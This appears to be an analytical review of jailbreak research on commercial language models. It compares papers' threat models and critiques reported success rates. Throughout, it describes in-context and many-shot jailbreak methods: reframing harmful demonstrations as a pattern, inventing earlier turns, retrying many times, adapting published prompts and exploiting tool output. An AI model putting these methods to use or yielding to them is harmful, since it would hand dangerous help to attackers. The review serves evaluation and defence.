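Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how a model chooses its next token. A higher temperature makes it choose less likely tokens more often. On Claude Fable 5.1, callers must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Anthropic tells callers to leave out the sampling settings on Claude Fable 5.2 as well, and GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature. Polyakov and Kuznetsov allowed their attacker to change the temperature but found that this made no significant difference to the success rate, so an attacker loses little without the setting.

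The loss of token probabilities may hurt researchers more than attackers. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them. Some other GPT-6 models can, but only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The minimal adversary never sees these probabilities, but Anil and colleagues needed them to fit the many-shot law, and had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because those models didn't return them. Without the probabilities, outside researchers can only count successful attacks.

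Anthropic has also limited changes to a conversation's history. When Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages that came before this reasoning have changed. Anthropic applies this check to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1 and several other models.

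This check is meant to stop distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output, including its reasoning. It does little against in-context jailbreaks, because a caller who writes the whole conversation has no genuine reasoning to send back, so the check has nothing to compare. Anthropic's developer guide still allows invented replies on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models with the check.

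Other changes have given callers more room or information. In October 2026, Anthropic raised the maximum request size on its own API from 32 to 128 megabytes. On recent Claude models, a caller can add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt. When Claude refuses a request, the API response includes the policy category that triggered the refusal. This helps honest developers whose applications have stopped working, but it also gives attackers more feedback than a bare refusal would.

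A novice can use most of these controls without programming. Anthropic's developer console has a playground, a web page that supports every setting of the main API, according to Anthropic's August 2026 release notes. Having somewhere to enter the attack text is the easiest requirement for a novice to meet, especially when the attack fits in one message.

### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

Polyakov and Kuznetsov ran 3,479 probes in their own work, each a single prompt sent to a model. They used 1,550 to compare variations of the attack on GPT-5.4 and 1,699 to survey all ten models. They used another 220 to test GPT-5.4 on requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and the remaining ten to try to get longer answers.

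GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each response from 0 (a complete refusal) to 4 (a detailed harmful answer). A response counted as a success if it scored at least 2 and the model also marked it as containing harmful content.

The researchers learned from their comparisons which features of the prompt mattered, but someone who reuses the attack needs only the finished prompt, not the probes or the judge. Finding a version that worked also took less work than the total number of probes suggests, because earlier versions already succeeded about half the time on the researchers' five test requests. However, that total doesn't reflect the knowledge that two security researchers brought to the project.

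Polyakov and Kuznetsov gave OpenAI the full details of the attack, including the prompts, before publication. They argue that keeping the method secret would add little security, because any user who can construct a prompt can carry out the attack. But a user must also know what prompt to construct, and being able to reuse a published prompt doesn't make it easy to discover. Their other argument, that publication lets researchers and providers develop defences, doesn't depend on how easy the attack is to discover.

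Producing the demonstrations also took the original researchers more effort than it would take a later user. Anil and colleagues needed hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They generated these with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and they note that an open-source model of this kind could also generate them. They thought it feasible for people to write the demonstrations by hand, too. At five minutes each, 256 demonstrations would take about 21 hours. Ten would take less than an hour, so an attacker who needs only a short prompt has little need for a second model.

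Writing demonstrations can also require knowledge of the subject. Anil and colleagues give the example of someone who wants help with a biological weapon but doesn't have the information to write demonstrations about one. They tested whether demonstrations on other subjects would work instead. These worked as well as demonstrations on the target subject in some tests and failed in others, depending on which subjects they covered. Lacking subject knowledge therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

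An attacker who copies a published prompt may find that it no longer works. Timm and colleagues collected techniques from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, but adapted most of them rather than copying the text. They expected exact copies to work less well because providers patch prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism often carries over to a new prompt. They didn't measure how quickly copies stop working, but their expectation is reasonable for Polyakov and Kuznetsov's attack, since OpenAI had the prompts before the public did and has since released several new models.

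Adapting a method takes more skill than copying it and less than inventing it. Timm and colleagues' main experiment gives a rough idea of how much that skill helps. They wrote code for 67 techniques, including demonstrations of earlier compliance, and combined them to build attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose another 500. All were fixed in advance, so no attack adapted to the model's answers.

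An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) met this standard. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (2%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) did.

The expert's advantage came largely from using only a few techniques that worked. The expert and the random search found much the same weaknesses, so experience mostly saved time on models that were already vulnerable. Neither found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

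The random search program chose from a library that specialists had collected, adapted and coded. A novice would first have to get a similar library, so patience alone would not be enough. The experiment suggests that a novice depends heavily on other people's work, while an experienced attacker can replace a method that has stopped working. However, it covered many kinds of jailbreak, so the size of the expert's advantage may be different for in-context attacks.

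An attacker who has a method needs little patience to try it repeatedly. In the survey, Polyakov and Kuznetsov tried each of five requests about 34 times on GPT-5.4, using more than one variant of the attack. Fewer than 2% of the tries succeeded, but three of the five requests got a harmful answer at least once. A person could send 34 prompts by hand in an afternoon, and could read the answers without an automated judge.

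Repeated attempts leave a record, which makes the provider more likely to notice them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives businesses a dashboard of blocked requests, sorted by the identifiers they assign to their own users. The number of attempts may therefore depend on how long the account lasts rather than how long the attacker is willing to continue.

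### Telling a correct answer from a wrong one

An attack can succeed by the usual measures and still give the attacker instructions that don't work. Polyakov and Kuznetsov's judge scored how complete and specific a harmful answer was, not whether it was correct. The successful answers in their HarmBench test averaged 619 words, but a long, detailed answer can still be wrong. They used no second judge or human reviewers, and they list both as future improvements.

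Timm and colleagues had specialists in attacking models, rather than in weapons or hacking, check their automated judges. The specialists read 600 responses and counted one as a jailbreak only if it was relevant and gave specific, actionable guidance. For highly technical requests, the answer also had to be specific and consistent enough that an expert could, hypothetically, assess its accuracy. The automated judges agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the judges could recognise an answer that looked like real help, but the exercise did not establish that the help was correct.

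Subject experts reviewed the more technical half of the requests. In chemistry and explosives, they partly disagreed about whether particular requests were scientifically reasonable and how harmful they were. Judging an answer is probably at least as hard as judging the request, and a novice would have to do it alone.

Small chances of error also accumulate over a long procedure. If an answer has ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An expert might notice a faulty step and correct it. A novice can't tell which step is wrong, and may learn of the error only after a failed attempt, which could be expensive, conspicuous or dangerous to the person making it. A novice who got the answer from an open-weight model or a website would be equally unable to check it.

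This requirement matters much less for other harms. Anyone can tell whether a message sounds threatening, and someone who requests malicious code can often run it to see what it does. In Polyakov and Kuznetsov's HarmBench test, the attack worked far more often on harassment than on drugs or violence, so it was most effective where a novice would need the least expertise to use the answer. However, the test had only 20 requests, and only two concerned harassment.

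## How do jailbreak papers limit the attacker they study?

Two studies of Claude Fable 5 from mid-2026 reached different results, but both can be right because they studied different attackers. Timm and colleagues fixed 1,500 attacks in advance, tested whether any of them worked on most requests in a dangerous subject, and found no such universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model that made hundreds of thousands of attempts on three models, adapting some of them to earlier answers. It counted each harmful answer as a success if at least four of five judge models confirmed it, and found 620 from Fable 5.

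No experiment can cover everything a person might try, so researchers have to limit the attacker they study. They usually set out these limits in a short section on the threat model.

### What "black-box" leaves open

Recent papers mostly agree that a black-box attacker can't see the model's internals, but they differ on what else the attacker can see and do.

Some papers let the attacker see only the model's final text. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who gets this text through either an API or the provider's website. The attacker in *DoubtProbe* may learn even less from a refusal, because the system shows the same kind of refusal whether the model or the checker triggered it.

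Other attackers also see token probabilities. In *TASO*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call their access to OpenAI's models black-box, but they assume the API returns log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens. These make it much easier to search for a working prompt. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of a compliant opening from 0.01% to 0.1%. An attacker who sees the probabilities knows to keep the change, but one who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both times and can't tell that the change helped.

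Researchers have no settled name for access that includes token probabilities. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call it "blackbox (with logits)", where logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities, and distinguish it from access to the generated text alone. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it gray-box. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities, so an attack that needs them can't run on it as described.

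A third kind of attacker studies an open model before attacking the target. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has "strict" black-box access to the target but can examine the internals of a separate open model and use what it learns to write prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on defences, also rules out white-box access to the target but includes prompts made with white-box access to another model. This attacker must be able to run and analyse a model. The provider sees none of that preparation, because it happens on the attacker's own computers.

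Papers also disagree about whether the attacker may invent earlier turns of the conversation. Timm and colleagues include this among their techniques, but Polyakov and Kuznetsov rule it out. Sun and colleagues let the attacker customise prompts "beyond the system prompt" with whatever features the API offers, which could be read as either allowing or excluding invented turns.

A single-turn attack can still involve a lot of preparation. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker to send the target only one message, but the attacker can first call other models to help write it.

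### Ten threat models compared

The table also includes one study with human attackers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic asked outside testers to break the classifiers that guard its models. "Not stated" means that a paper's definition of its attacker doesn't cover the point, although its experiments may make the answer clear.

| Paper | Access | Turns allowed | Query budget | Helper models | System prompt or earlier turns | Defences in place | Success criterion |
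|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Final text | One | Not stated | None needed | Neither | OpenAI's live API | Automated score of at least 2 out of 4, plus harmful content |
| Timm and colleagues | Final text | One message and fixed follow-ups | 1,500 fixed attacks | Allowed in preparation | Both among the listed techniques | Providers' live APIs | Three automated scores; a universal jailbreak must work on over 75% of a subject's requests |
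| Xu and colleagues (*SoK*) | Black-box and white-box | Not stated | Not stated | Stand-in models allowed | No pre-filled replies | Filters or changes to the model | Judge compares the answer with the original request |
| Yin and colleagues | Final outcome | One prompt | Not stated | Not stated | Neither | Their own checker | Prompt passes the checker and a judge finds the answer harmful |
| Chen, Meng and colleagues | Final text | Not stated | As few calls as possible; 25 in one test | An open model, studied from the inside | Not stated | Provider's moderation and rate limits | Harmful or prohibited content |
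| Wang and colleagues | Text and token probabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Open models, with full access | Not stated | Not stated | Person or classifier finds that the answer is harmful and fits the request |
| Sun and colleagues | Final text | One or many | Not stated | Optional attacking model | Whatever the API offers "beyond the system prompt" | Formal model ignores third-party defences | Content that providers' policies prohibit |
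| Xu, Ying and colleagues | Final text | One | One call per finished prompt | Yes, to write the prompt | No access to the system prompt | None, then an added filter | GPT-4 labels the answer unsafe |
| Nasr and colleagues | Three levels, up to white-box | Not stated | Deliberately large | Yes | Not stated | Twelve published defences | Benchmarks chosen for each defence, plus manual checks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Prompts to a guarded model | Not stated | Over 1,700 hours on the final system | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's classifiers | All eight set questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model |

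Almost every paper describes the attacker's access fairly carefully, but six of the ten give no figure for the attacker's budget. The success criteria also differ so much that the success rates can hardly be compared. For example, the judge in *SoK* has to compare the answer with the original request, while the judge that Xu, Ying and colleagues used was given only the answer. They acknowledge that their success rate doesn't show whether the answers are correct or usable.

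Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the criterion for success can matter by running eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, had a 96.0% success rate when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted. The rate was 2.7% when another model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were. For Vicuna, one of the three models, they read the 50 answers that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

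A software setting can limit the attacker even if the threat model doesn't mention it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an in-context jailbreak with 20 demonstrations. By the stricter measure, it succeeded on 0% of requests with Llama 2 and 44% with Vicuna, though Vicuna answered 24% of the requests even without the attack. Both models ran with a context of 2,048 tokens, which leaves about 100 tokens for each demonstration. If the demonstrations were longer than that, part of the attack never reached the model, and the 0% partly reflects this limit.

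### What each exclusion does to the result

Suppose that one attacker can use any attack in a set A and another can use any attack in a larger set B, which contains all of A. Then

best success rate in A ≤ best success rate in B

If a more restricted attacker succeeds, a less restricted one can too, but we learn little about the less restricted attacker when the more restricted one fails. A failure by the less restricted attacker is more reassuring, but experiments test only some of the attacks available to it, so the best one may be untested.

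Xu and colleagues forbid pre-filled replies because they want to measure the model's own behaviour rather than outside manipulation. This matters little for newer Claude models, which reject such replies anyway. Leaving out invented earlier assistant turns is more serious, since callers can still write them on Claude and they are a natural place to put demonstrations. A test without them may miss attacks that an API customer could carry out, though the loss may be small if a longer prompt can make up for a different layout, as Anil and colleagues concluded. If an attack succeeds without invented turns, the finding applies more broadly, because people who can't write the model's side of the conversation could try it too.

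A single-turn test misses attackers who build up to a request over several turns. It can also make a filter look more effective than it is. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some filters read each prompt separately, so a request that develops over a conversation can get past them.

Yin and colleagues leave out attacks through tools, and Timm and colleagues scored only text answers, with no agent acting on them. According to Timm and colleagues, models sometimes treat tool output as more authoritative than the user's message, so a chat test may understate how vulnerable the same model is as an agent. A judge that reads only text may also record a successful attack as a failure, because an agent can do something harmful and then describe it in harmless terms.

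**Fine-tuning.** Polyakov and Kuznetsov assume that the attacker can't retrain the model, and *SoK* makes the same assumption. This excludes nobody when the model is closed and its provider doesn't sell fine-tuning. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away, so there the assumption excludes an obvious attacker. Researchers often use open-weight models as stand-ins for commercial ones. A low success rate on such a model shows that it resists certain prompts, not that it is safe to release.

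**The provider's filters.** Attacks tested without filters look at least as successful as they would be in practice, and some look far more successful. Xu, Ying and colleagues ran eight attacks on 11 models, with and without a simple filter. The filter was a second copy of the same model, instructed to score how likely each request was to be harmful. Without it, two of the attacks had similar average success rates, 61% and 57%. With it, the first fell to 2% and the second only to 43%.

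Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past a filter on the prompt and a filter on the answer. They found that nearly every attack they tested was detectable by at least one filter, and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. But a provider runs particular filters, and the best filter against one attack may be poor against another. With no filter, one attack got Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, to give harmful answers to 67% of requests. Between 0% and 91% of its attempts escaped detection, depending on which of six filters was in place.

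### One message, or as many as you like

A paper that allows only one message leaves out the ordinary persistent user, who asks for the missing step, rewords the question after a refusal, or says that the answer was too vague. None of this takes any skill, so even the weakest realistic attacker can follow up, which the attacker in the paper can't. The restriction doesn't exclude well-prepared attackers, who can do most of their work before they send anything.

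Papers that limit the attacker to one message may still allow many tries. Polyakov and Kuznetsov made about 34 tries at each request on GPT-5.4, while Xu, Ying and colleagues submitted each finished prompt once. Their success rates are therefore for different attackers, even though both papers study "single-turn" attacks.

If a paper assumes unlimited calls, its results may not apply to an attacker with one account, little money and a reason to avoid a ban. Chen, Meng and colleagues criticise the many earlier studies that allow hundreds of calls, because providers limit usage and may slow down or suspend accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. Their own attacker tries to use as few calls as possible, but they count only calls to the target and leave out the work done on the open model.

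Unlimited calls can also make an attack look better than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

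They then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. Some of the requests weren't very harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which makes all of these numbers higher than they should be. Even so, a paper that reports the best of many tries should also report how often repeating the unaltered request works.

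### The dispute over realism

Studying a narrow attacker can make success rates easier to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison valid. In their framework, a threat model has to specify the success criterion, the range of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If all of these stay fixed while the model changes, the difference in success rates is evidence about the model.

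Even then, the judge's errors can make the comparison misleading. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so one appears to give harmful answers 60% of the time and the other 46%. They recommend that researchers report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

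A narrow scope also helps to isolate a cause. In their experiment on mixed demonstrations, Dai and Patel couldn't have separated the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of argument if their attacker had been free to argue with the model.

Critics object to narrow tests for opposite reasons. Xin and colleagues think tests of bare models exaggerate the danger, and the filter results support them, while Nasr and colleagues think most tests of defences understate it. Nasr's team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences against prompt injection had attack success rates as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% once the attacker could adapt.

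Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attacker ample computing power, as security researchers usually do, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Chen, Meng and colleagues would call such an attacker unrealistic, but they are asking a different question. A company worried about a few determined people with a lot to gain should look at the attacker with ample computing power. If it wants to know how many of its ordinary customers could get a harmful answer, it needs the attacker limited to 25 calls.

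Experience in attacking deployed systems matters as well as budget. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and contrasts this with earlier work that relied mainly on academic attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of its classifiers without finding a jailbreak that answered all the target questions in detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result does not hold for all attackers.

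Each criticism is right about some papers. Results look more impressive when an attack is tested on a model without defences or a defence is tested against a weak attacker. A reader should therefore first check which defences an attack paper included, or how strong an attacker a defence paper used. The evidence from Nasr and colleagues suggests that a near-zero success rate against fixed attacks is a poor reason to trust a defence.

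### A checklist, applied to one paper

The questions below apply to any jailbreak paper. The answers describe the paper by Timm and colleagues, whose results a company might well use to choose a model.

| Question | Answer for Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | One attack that works on over 75% of requests in a subject such as biology or cyber threats |
| What does the attacker see? | The model's text answers, but the attacks don't make use of them |
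| What can the attacker write? | Unclear. The list of techniques includes system prompts and invented turns, but the description of the tests has each attack arriving as a single user message, sometimes with fixed follow-ups |
| Can the attacker adapt to the answers? | No. The tests exclude any search that learns from the target's responses |
| How many tries are there? | 1,500 attacks, of which a program chose 1,000 at random and one expert chose 500. Each had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a subject, then half of 24 others, before it faced all 72 |
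| What help does the attacker have? | A library of 67 techniques that specialists collected and coded |
| Which defences are on? | Whatever each provider runs on its commercial API |
| Which settings did the researchers choose? | Mostly high levels of reasoning, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak |
| Who decides what counts as success? | Three automated scores, which missed 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct |
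| Who is left out? | People who adapt their attacks, people who use agents, and beginners without the library |

The reasoning level used in a test affects how far to trust the result when no jailbreak is found. Timm and colleagues describe a high level as the conservative choice, which is true for showing that a model is vulnerable but not for showing that it is secure, because an API customer can often choose a lower level. They first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning.

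The jailbreaks that the judges missed could keep an attack below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the judges missed 24% of successes on every attack, one that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%. In biology, where they missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But they may have missed some universal jailbreaks.

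The screening rounds are a smaller concern because an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the first round only about 3% of the time if its successes were independent.

These limits make the bad results more trustworthy than the good ones. Grok 4.5 failed against 63 randomly assembled attacks even though it was reasoning at a high level, the attacks couldn't adapt and the judges tended to undercount. An attacker with fewer restrictions would do at least as well. The clean result for Claude Fable 5 covers only fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker got harmful answers from that model in the other study. A company choosing between the two models can reasonably prefer Fable 5 on this evidence. But to decide whether Fable 5 is secure enough for a particular use, the company would need a test in which the attacker could learn from each refusal.

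## How often do these attacks succeed on current models?

Polyakov and Kuznetsov made the most direct measurement of an in-context jailbreak on recent commercial models by sending 3,479 prompts to ten OpenAI models. They report success rates of 100%, 24% and 1.7% for GPT-5.4 in different parts of their paper, so quoting only one of these figures is misleading.

Both researchers work for a security company, which has a commercial interest in attacks that look serious, and nobody checked their automated judge's scores. These aren't reasons to dismiss the results, and the paper gives enough detail to check most of the arithmetic, but some of its conclusions are stronger than its data support.

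### Plain demonstrations and reframed ones

Polyakov and Kuznetsov first compared 31 versions of their attack on GPT-5.4. They tried each version ten times on each of five harmful requests, for a total of 50 tries per version. Three requests asked for malicious code, one for help picking a lock, and one for an incendiary weapon.

In one comparison, researchers kept the demonstrations the same and changed only how the prompt presented them. The attack failed in all 50 tries when the demonstrations were written as plain questions and answers. When the researchers recast them as an abstract pattern for the model to complete, 29 of 50 tries (58%) produced a harmful answer, a difference far too large to be luck. The attack also failed in all 50 tries when the prompt contained no harmful demonstrations, so reframing alone wasn't enough.

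Polyakov and Kuznetsov conclude from the failure of plain demonstrations that developers have hardened modern models against this older kind of in-context attack. The evidence for this is thin, since the prompt held only six demonstrations, three of them harmful. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, five plain demonstrations almost always failed against GPT-4 but ten often succeeded, so GPT-4 might well have resisted this prompt too. Zero successes in 50 tries is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 7%. They didn't try dozens or hundreds of plain demonstrations, so their work doesn't show whether many-shot jailbreaking succeeds on GPT-5.4.

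Other small changes to the prompt had large effects. Reordering the same demonstrations gave success rates between 6% and 76%, and small wording changes gave rates between 42% and 100%. Dai and Patel also found that order mattered on open-weight models, though the effect was smaller. A success rate therefore describes one prompt much better than a kind of attack, and a company that happened to test a weak version of an attack would think its model was nearly safe.

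### From 100% to 24%

The 100% success rate comes from one of the 31 versions, which succeeded in all 50 of its tries. Polyakov and Kuznetsov chose it by comparing the versions on the same five requests, so the rate may overstate how well it would do on new ones. The scoring was also lenient. In a separate check, the judge gave a 68-word response its top score, which is meant for a fully detailed harmful answer.

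The paper attributes the 100% success rate to its final attack, which combines the best setting from each comparison. But 31 other versions, with 50 tries each, account for all 1,550 tries in this part of the study, so the final attack's success rate on the five requests is unknown.

The final attack succeeded in 48 of 200 tries (24%) on 20 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with ten tries per request. GPT-5.4 refused all 20 requests when each was sent once without the attack.

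| Subject | Requests | Successful tries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Other illegal activity | 4 | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Fraud | 3 | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Weapons | 4 | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| Drugs | 3 | 1 of 30 | 3.3% |
| Violence | 4 | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Attacks involving weapons, drugs or violence succeeded in 7 of 110 tries, about 6%. Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that safety training covers physical harm more heavily than harassment or fraud. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

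The only success in the violence category was on a request about making a biological toxin, probably the most dangerous request in the set. Ten of the 16 successes in the illegal activity category came from a single request about picking a lock. The researchers' published example of the final prompt includes a demonstration on the same subject, so the model may have been partly repeating what it had just read. Without the lock-picking request, the overall success rate falls to 20%.

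The reported 95% confidence interval around the 24% success rate is 19% to 30%. This interval treats the 200 tries as independent, but they covered only 20 different requests, and tries at the same request tended to turn out the same way. Counting each request as one piece of evidence widens the interval to roughly 10% to 39%.

The drop from 100% to 24% has ordinary explanations. The attack had not been tried on the HarmBench requests before, and many of them were probably harder. The researchers had also changed the prompt to get longer answers, which may have lowered the success rate. They tried ten ways of handling answer length, once each, and five failed.

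### The unexplained 1.7%

The third figure comes from Polyakov and Kuznetsov's survey of all ten models, which covered five harmful requests. GPT-5.4 gave a harmful answer in three of its 172 tries (1.7%). At the HarmBench rate, it would have given about 41.

The researchers don't explain this gap in the paper. They write in one place that the survey used their final attack, but in another they count a request as answered if any try succeeded "across all attack variants", which suggests that they used several versions. If they did, weak versions could have lowered the average.

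It's hard to explain the whole gap that way, however. The researchers' starting version, before any improvements, appears in six of their seven comparisons, and each time it succeeded in 52% to 58% of tries on the five comparison requests. If the survey used the same requests, nearly all of its versions must have been much worse than the starting version.

The survey may instead have used harder requests. Eight of the 20 HarmBench requests got no harmful answer in ten tries, and five requests like these could easily produce a rate near zero. OpenAI could also have changed its filters or the model between experiments. The paper doesn't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

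The 24% figure is the most useful of the three because it comes from a known version of the attack, tested on requests that the researchers hadn't used to develop it. The 100% figure shows how well the attack can work on favourable requests. We can't interpret the 1.7% figure without knowing what the researchers sent.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt can still mean that most requests eventually get an answer. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives a rough idea of how far the per-attempt and per-request rates can differ. Polyakov and Kuznetsov report both rates for each model in the survey. The table compares the share of requests that each model answered at least once with the share the formula predicts from the model's average per-attempt rate. Each request got 31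 to 35 tries on average.

| Model | Successful tries | Rate per attempt | Predicted rate per request | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 154 | 14.9% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 23 of 161 | 14.3% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 167 | 4.2% | 76% | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 172 | 1.7% | 45% | 3 of 5 |
| Six other models | 0 of 1,045 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 each |

GPT-5.4's three successes fell on three of the five requests, so the success rate was 1.7% per attempt but 60% per request. The formula predicts 45% per request, or between two and three of the five, so this result is not surprising. With only five requests, the 60% is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 88%.

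The formula is much less accurate on the HarmBench test. With p = 24% and k = 10, it predicts that about 94% of requests, or 19 of the 20, will get at least one harmful answer, but only 12 did.

The reason is that some requests are much easier than others. Suppose that a model always answers one request and always refuses another. Its average rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that ten tries will succeed on 99.9% of requests. In fact they'll succeed on half, however often the attacker repeats them. More generally, if request i has its own success rate pᵢ and the average of these rates is p̄, then

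average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

The two sides are equal only when every request is equally easy or k is 1. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

In the HarmBench test, GPT-5.4 answered one request in all ten tries, seven in two to eight tries, four in one try, and eight in none. The results are more spread out than Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest when they describe the requests as either highly vulnerable or completely resistant, since the four requests answered once are neither. Some of the eight that were never answered may be similar to those four, because a request with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten tries 35% of the time.

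Tries can also affect each other if the provider suspends the account or the attacker learns from each refusal. The formula doesn't account for these effects, and the survey didn't measure them.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov are still right that an average rate can make a model look safer than it is. The share of requests answered at least once is the relevant measure for someone who wants one answer and can try 34 times. The average rate is more useful to a company that wants to know how much harmful text a fixed number of attack prompts will produce.

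### What zero successes can show

Polyakov and Kuznetsov call the six models with no successes "robust" and describe their resistance as "absolute rather than statistical", but 175 tries are too few to show that resistance is absolute. If attacks succeeded against a model 2.2% of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 50 chance of seeing no successes in 175 tries, so success rates up to about 2.2% are compatible with the result. If the true rate were 2%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 35 independent tries.

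The paper classes GPT-5.4 as "fragile" at a measured rate of 1.7%, although the researchers can't rule out a higher rate, 2.2%, for a "robust" model. The difference between GPT-5.4 and any one of the six could be due to chance. If three successes fell at random among the combined 347 tries sent to GPT-5.4 and one of the models with 175 tries, all three would land on GPT-5.4 about 12% of the time.

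The attack never succeeded in 1,045 tries against the six models combined, which suggests that its average success rate against them is below about 0.4%. Most of them probably resist this attack better than GPT-5.4 does.

However, they resisted an attack that Polyakov and Kuznetsov had tuned entirely on another model, GPT-5.4. The researchers acknowledge that the best version of the attack may differ from model to model. An attacker who spent 1,550 tries tuning a prompt for GPT-5.2 might get a different result.

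Other jailbreaks also give reason to doubt that any model's resistance is absolute. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had jailbroken every system it tested. Its testers used many methods, so this doesn't show that an in-context attack would work on the six OpenAI models. They needed much longer to get help with biological misuse than with other harmful content, which fits the lower rates for physical harm in the HarmBench test.

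Newer models in the survey were sometimes less safe than the versions before them. There were no successful attacks on GPT-5, seven on GPT-5.1, none on GPT-5.2 and three on GPT-5.4. Polyakov and Kuznetsov also see a pattern of newer models being safer, since the success rate falls from 14.9% on GPT-4.1 to 1.7% on GPT-5.4, but this holds only among the four models on which any attack succeeded.

None of the survey's attacks succeeded against the three "Pro" models, OpenAI's more expensive versions. The researchers suggest that OpenAI gave these models extra safety training. But Pro models also use more computation on each answer, and Timm and colleagues found that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The survey can't show how much each explanation contributes. This matters to customers because they can often change how much a model reasons but can't change its training.

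### Other tests of demonstrations alone

Measuring how much demonstrations contribute requires testing the same requests with and without them, as Zhang and colleagues did in their multimodal study. In text-only attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model answered 21% of the requests without demonstrations, and adding twelve harmful demonstrations raised the success rate by 41 percentage points. Quoting only the final rate would overstate the demonstrations' effect, because that rate includes requests the model answered without them.

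They also found that harmful demonstrations made attacks on GPT-5.4 more successful, so the evidence against that model depends less on one security company. They had strengthened the demonstrations, so this doesn't contradict the finding that a few plain ones failed. They counted an answer only as harmful or not, while Polyakov and Kuznetsov required a minimum score for detail, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

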